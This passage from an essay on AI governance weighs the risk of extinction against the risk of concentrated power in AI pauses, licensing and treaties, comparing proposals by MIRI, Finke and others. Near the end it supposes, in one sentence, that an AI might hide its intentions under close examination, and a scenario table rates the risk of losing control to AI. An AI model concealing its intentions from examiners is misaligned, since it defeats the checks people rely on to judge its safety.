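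Hutchinson still worries that she is partly following the mood of her community. Her caution seems right, because a cause can become more popular without any change in the risk. But popularity might make the risk easier to reduce, since politicians are more likely to act on a danger that a broad coalition takes seriously.

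## What the argument implies for pauses, licences and treaties

The world government in the last calculation is an extreme case. Most actual proposals to restrain AI would grant much less power than that, and a few would grant no new power at all. The reply from irreversibility doesn't distinguish between them, because it compares extinction with concentrated power in general. But the reply depends on people being able to take the power back, and they can do that far more easily from a regulator that a parliament can abolish than from an army that has no rival.

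### From a single company to a single superpower

Carlsmith uses the term *capability restraint* for deliberately slowing, limiting or stopping the development of more capable AI. Some forms hardly concentrate power. A company can drop out of the race, or get ahead of its rivals and then use its lead to work on safety. It needs nobody's permission and can reverse the decision at any time. But the other companies keep going, so a company with a six-month lead has only six months for safety work before they catch up.

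Under national licensing, a company would have to submit a *safety case*, a detailed argument that its next system will be safe, before going ahead. The regulator's staff would see the company's secrets, but the companies would keep competing. Carlsmith isn't very worried about this, because governments already have the power to forbid new technologies. But Mattila, who interviewed David Krueger as a sceptic, objects that heavy regulation helps politically connected firms concentrate power among themselves, and that controls on software threaten free speech. Those would be real harms, but in a working democracy voters and courts could undo them.

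This arrangement fails between rival states. Suppose the United States asks an international body to approve its next system. The inspectors need to see how the system works, and some may be working for China, so Washington will expect its secrets to reach a hidden Chinese project. The rivals could avoid the problem by sharing everything, which tends to merge their projects into one. One of them could become strong enough to impose limits on the other. Or everyone could stop, but then they would have no agreed way to start again. Carlsmith says the pull towards concentrated power is his "most salient concern" about restraint doing more harm than good.

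| Form of restraint | Who gains power | How people could take it back |
|---|---|---|
| A company slows down by itself | Nobody, though rivals may pull ahead | The company can start again at any time |
| A national regulator licenses AI projects | Officials who can forbid AI but own none | Voters, legislators and courts can change the law |
| Rival states limit AI by treaty | The states that run inspections and enforcement | A major member can leave or stop enforcing |
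| One shared or national project builds all advanced AI | Whoever controls the project | Members would have to break it up while it held the strongest AI |
| One state enforces limits through military supremacy | That state's leaders | Only people inside the state could restrain it |

Few people need the reply from irreversibility to defend a licensing law, because few expect such a law to end democracy. They need it to defend a single AI project or a dominant military power, where the power would be hardest to take back. Carlsmith is most concerned about plans that depend on AI-powered military dominance by one country or coalition, "even a democratic one".

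### Why critics expect a police state

Matthew Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that a long pause would push the world towards the bottom of that table. He notes that nearly every government would like a high minimum tax on capital, but tax havens survive because undercutting other countries attracts their money. A country that broke a ban on AI could gain far more, perhaps becoming richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. So a lasting ban would probably need a world government, and perhaps wars against the countries that refused to join.

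Falling costs make the problem worse. Matthew Barnett infers from an estimate of the human brain's computing power that engineers may eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which is also the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty. In 2023 that much computing cost roughly $1 million. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even a ban that made hardware about ten times as expensive might cause a delay of only a decade. Algorithms improve faster still, often through small experiments and ideas that researchers share online. He thinks that to stop this progress in algorithms, governments would need "an unprecedented global monitoring apparatus" and a police force that suppressed what people normally regard as free speech.

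Nick Bostrom had already described such policing. His *vulnerable world hypothesis*, published in 2019, is that technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world gets much stronger policing and global governance. In a passage that Matthew Barnett quotes at length, Bostrom imagined a response to a case in which one person could start a pandemic that killed billions. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, and its cameras and microphones send a constant stream to computers that look for suspicious behaviour. "Freedom officers" in "patriot monitoring stations" review the alarms and can send a drone or a police unit. Citizens may not take the tag off. Bostrom argued that the likelier the hypothesis is, the stronger the reason to accept such powers, but he did not claim that the hypothesis is true or that the tag would be desirable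 on balance.

Some of Bostrom's critics reply that a government with these powers might not use them to prevent catastrophe. Governments could already stop subsidising fossil fuels and wasteful farming, but most don't, because the people who profit are better organised than the people who pay. A world government would face the same lobbying, with much more at stake. It would also have to stay in power, so it might turn its cameras on dissidents and suppress any invention that threatened its position, even a vaccine or a better mask that would have made an engineered plague less deadly. And it would want its own nuclear weapons and powerful AI. People might give up their freedom and remain in nearly as much danger of extinction.

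This is a serious objection to the reply from irreversibility, which assumes that concentrated power would at least make us safer. It applies most strongly to general surveillance. A government learns little from a register of AI chips about what its citizens think or whom they meet, so the register would be much less useful against dissidents. The objection also doesn't show that governments never act on shared dangers, since the nuclear powers that signed the 1963 treaty stopped testing their weapons above ground.

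Matthew Barnett would accept a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he thought the evidence fell well short of that. Much of his disagreement with MIRI is therefore about how likely such a catastrophe is. He adds that a police state could do lasting harm even if it ended. More than thirty years after German reunification, people in the former East were still much more likely than those in the West to vote for socialist politicians, and he thinks a totalitarian culture could similarly persist after a pause ended.

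His comparison with tax havens has a weakness, as an example from Carlsmith shows. Suppose a government believes the risk of extinction is 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if a rival does, and eventually only 10 percent if both hold back. If the rival is racing, the government has reason to race too. But if the rival is holding back, breaking the agreement adds 40 percentage points to the risk that the government's own people will die. No country runs that kind of risk by becoming a tax haven, so governments that believed these numbers would need much less policing. Carlsmith accepts that a leader who didn't believe them might race regardless of what anyone else did.

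### The length of a pause

The amount of force a pause needs depends heavily on how long it has to last. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to train an AI of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. If algorithms went on improving at that rate, their treaty's limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to shrink too:

16 ÷ 3 ≈ 5 chips after one year

16 ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.6 of a chip after three years

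Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. They don't know whether anyone could monitor these machines, and they think it would be wrong to try, so they want to prohibit the research as well. Inspectors would then have to watch people instead of home computers. The treaty body could track where former AI researchers work and place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. The leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, but Scher and colleagues estimate that millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. If a few clever outsiders could make the important discoveries, inspectors would have many more people to watch.

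Carlsmith finds this prospect "extremely scary", and much scarier than controls on chips. But he thinks a large coalition could rely mainly on chip controls for a few years, and perhaps longer. At the recent pace of progress in algorithms, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow that progress, because fewer people would work on algorithms and they would have less computing power for experiments. So the critics' case is strong against a pause of several decades, but much weaker against one of three or four years.

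Bostrom now favours short pauses for another reason. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he counts only the interests of people alive today, who go on dying of disease and old age while they wait. If safe superintelligence could extend their average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, launching it at once would be better for them than never having it, as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97 percent. When he allows for safety research during a delay, the best delay is usually less than ten years. Under many of the assumptions he tries, developers should move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

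Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and so tolerates a longer wait, but his test is similar. He puts the existential risk from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent a year. If safe superintelligence would remove that risk, another year of pause helps humanity's long-term survival if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. He deliberately starts with an idealised pause with no side effects. If each year of enforcement added a 0.3 percent chance of a permanent tyranny about as bad as extinction, the year would have to lower the AI risk by about 0.4 points. Safety researchers might easily manage that in the first few years, when simple improvements are still available, but might not in the fifteenth.

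### Krueger's three options

In the interview with Mattila, Krueger describes three courses that governments could take. They could "let it rip", allowing people to use AI freely and hoping it is aligned well enough when competition pushes people to let it make their decisions. They could "lock it down", which in practice means watching what everyone does with every computer. Or they could get rid of advanced AI and the means of making it.

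Krueger mentions the lockdown because Mattila had suggested a law that would keep a human in charge of important decisions. He replies that AI is software people can run on their own machines, and that a free version of any system tends to appear within about a year. Enforcing the law would therefore take unprecedented surveillance. He calls this "pretty dangerous from the concentration-of-power point of view", and also expects it to fail.

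His own choice is to remove the giant data centres, the most recent chips and the advanced manufacturing techniques behind them. Very few places have these, so governments would need to control some factories and large buildings, but could leave people's laptops and phones alone. Ending advanced chipmaking would reduce another danger that critics see in a pause, by preventing a build-up of better hardware. The computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about every two and a half years, so if chipmakers carried on during a ten-year pause, AI developers would return to hardware 16 times as powerful for the price. AI could then advance suddenly and give great power to whoever used the hardware first. A government that feared this jump might never end the pause.

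Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chip industry. A country that wanted to break a ban on AI development might then need ten years or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to stop it. The researchers decided to leave the chips in place, partly because governments would be more likely to agree and partly because people could keep using today's AI. That choice requires constant inspection, because a country that already has the chips could break the ban quickly. Removing the hardware would make the halt slower to reverse, but it would also leave the enforcers with less to watch. Even then, someone would have to stop countries from reopening the factories, and better algorithms might eventually need only ordinary computers.

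Krueger and MIRI argue that the time gained by a halt would also help against concentrated power. While the halt lasts, nobody can build the superhuman systems that would let a small group seize control. Legislators could use those years to decide who may command AI soldiers and how to protect people whose work AI has replaced. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders might make progress on power concentration a condition of lifting the halt. Even a government that doubts the danger of misalignment might sign a treaty if it feared that a rival would otherwise use AI to gain military supremacy.

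Carlsmith agrees that a pause might help preserve checks and balances, but he warns against assuming that it will. Safety researchers seldom lose knowledge during a pause, but the distribution of power can easily get worse. MIRI's treaty would leave existing AI in use, so a government could use it throughout the halt to watch its own citizens.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher rated the risks in each of MIRI's four geopolitical scenarios. One of those risks, "bad lock-in", includes a permanent global authoritarian regime.

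| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project to build superintelligence | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as in 2025 | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Rival states threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

On lock-in, a halt scores clearly better than a national project but no better than light regulation. Its advantage over light regulation comes entirely from the other three columns. This is hard to reconcile with Scher and colleagues' later defence of their treaty as the smaller threat to liberty, unless light regulation doesn't last. Barnett and Scher do expect governments to take a larger part as AI becomes important to their security. The scores are rough, unquantified judgements, but Barnett and Scher strongly favour a halt and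 still gave it a middling score for lock-in. They also admit that governments could abuse an off switch "for authoritarian ends".

### Whether temporary powers end

Matthew Barnett estimates a 10 to 50 percent chance that an open-ended restriction will delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He points out that scientists and governments have lifted some moratoriums quickly, including the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA and the 2014 one on making viruses more dangerous. Others have led to lasting restrictions. The pause in above-ground nuclear tests that began in 1958 led to the treaty of 1963, and many countries' bans on human cloning show no sign of ending. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended nuclear power for what was supposed to be three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close every plant. Building a nuclear plant is still legal in the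 United States, but strict regulation has helped keep nuclear capacity there roughly flat since 1990.

A temporary ban can become a lasting one without creating a lasting concentration of power. Germany kept holding free elections as it closed its reactors, and no official gained control of the state by closing them. These cases are better evidence that a pause could deprive the world of AI's benefits than that it would produce a dictator.

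Emergency powers are a closer comparison, because officials often have something to gain by keeping them. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and his successors kept renewing it for more than forty years. The record is a little better where Congress has to vote to keep a power. Sixteen surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 had expiry dates. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and let the other two lapse in 2020. Two American laws can't establish how often emergency powers end, but they show that an expiry date may achieve little.

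A simple model shows why. Suppose a power lasts five years at a time and has the same chance, p, of renewal at the end of each term. On average it lasts:

5 ÷ (1 − p) years

The power lasts ten years on average if each renewal has a 50 percent chance, and a century if the chance is 95 percent. A *sunset clause*, which ends a law on a fixed date unless somebody renews it, therefore does little when the person who holds the power can renew it alone. It does more when renewal requires a new vote by people who might lose from it. If officials can use the power to influence that vote, the chance of renewal may rise each time.

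International agreements have tended to fail in the other direction, since they have rarely held a great power that wanted to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed the exit terms of major arms-control and environmental treaties. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice given notice to leave the Paris climate agreement. Russia suspended its part in New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, which has since expired. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested a nuclear bomb. Some agreements do become permanent, however. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

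This record supports premise 2 for treaties between rivals, since each rival can end such a treaty by leaving. The record is less comforting for anyone who thinks ending one early might kill everyone.

### Writing an exit into a treaty

Finke found no treaty in the review with clear conditions for when its work would be done and its restrictions would end. Most of the treaties' exit terms deal with members who want to leave early. Finke proposes an agreement for a world in which the NATO countries and China sign but some other countries do not. The table compares this proposal with the draft from Scher and colleagues.

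| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible extension of two |
| Review | A conference of all members every three years | A new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limits |
| If the main powers can't agree | The restrictions continue | The agreement ends |
| Notice a member must give to leave | 12 months | Four months |

The third row matters most. Under MIRI's draft, an Executive Council can amend the treaty by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore keep the main restrictions in force by refusing to change them. Other countries could suggest amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. Under Finke's proposal, a single great power could end the arrangement after five years by refusing to renew it.

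Which arrangement is safer depends on which mistake people could correct. If a treaty ends too early and a superintelligence kills everyone, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. If it continues too long, people lose years of medical progress and prosperity, and the inspectors may become their rulers. Someone who accepts premise 2 will therefore prefer MIRI's rule. But the rule makes the inspectors' power harder to take back, which weakens the case for premise 2.

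Leaving is also harder under MIRI's draft. A departing country must first hand over its AI chips or permanently disable them. Other members could still sabotage or bomb its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. A country could therefore leave the treaty without escaping its restrictions. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that one country's departure could restart the race for all. Finke bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so members would have time to withdraw and respond if an outsider began to build one. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI.

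Both designs need a way to decide when the danger has passed. A fixed date is easy to check but has nothing to do with safety, and companies could spend the last months preparing to develop AI rapidly once the ban ends. Finke considers a panel of experts, who could judge the danger more accurately but might disagree with governments about which risks matter. Another possible condition is a long period without serious AI accidents, but somebody who wanted the ban to continue could cause one. Scher and colleagues include a single, globally monitored AI project among their possible conditions. Finke objects that such a project might become powerful compared with any member state, and that a state whose participation was essential could block it to keep the ban going.

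A ban that can be lifted only after proof of safety could become permanent by accident. Matthew Barnett doubts that anyone could provide such proof within decades, because an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. Carlsmith likewise warns supporters of restraint against very high fixed standards. He would rather have regulators decide at each new level of AI ability, weighing the danger of going ahead against the danger of waiting.

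### Checking the enforcers

Carlsmith suggests that divided oversight, sunset clauses and transparency could make a restraint regime harder to abuse, but he doesn't examine how well they work. MIRI's draft shows how difficult they are to apply, though it does divide some powers. Each country would face at most 20 surprise inspections a year, and both the inspected country and the country requesting the inspection would have to approve the inspectors. The United States and China would each check compliance independently and receive all the data. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad.

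The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues also limits the use of force. A member may attack AI facilities only as a last resort, may not annex territory or overthrow a government, and must publish the conditions under which it will stop. The Executive Council then reviews the attack. But the countries most able to attack are also the council's first members, so they would help to judge their own attacks. The article on disputes is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which encourages members to take cases to the International Court of Justice, but the article itself provides no appeal to a court.

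Most of these checks protect states from one another and do less for a citizen whose own government abuses the treaty. If officials falsely accused a scientist of forbidden research, the scientist would have to rely on the courts at home, which offer little protection in an autocracy. The public would also see little of what the inspectors found. The treaty's technical body could publish detailed information about AI models if its director thought this might be necessary to reduce the chance of extinction, so one official would largely decide what the public learns.

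Scher and colleagues mention a stronger safeguard against a bid for supremacy, in which American and Chinese officials could install "mutual killswitches" that let either country permanently shut down the other's AI data centres. Neither country could then count on its own data centres to conquer the other, so restraint between them would depend less on trust. The killswitches would not help if the two countries decided to rule the rest of the world together.

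A treaty could also let some powers expire sooner than others. Limits on chips could continue until members agreed to relax them, since those limits give a ruler little control over daily life. The powers to monitor researchers and attack data centres could expire every two years unless national legislatures voted to renew them. If a vote failed, the limits would remain in law, but enforcement would be weaker and anyone who broke them would be more likely to get away with it. Legislators would have to weigh that risk against the risk of abuse by inspectors, but they would do so while they still had the power to remove the inspectors.
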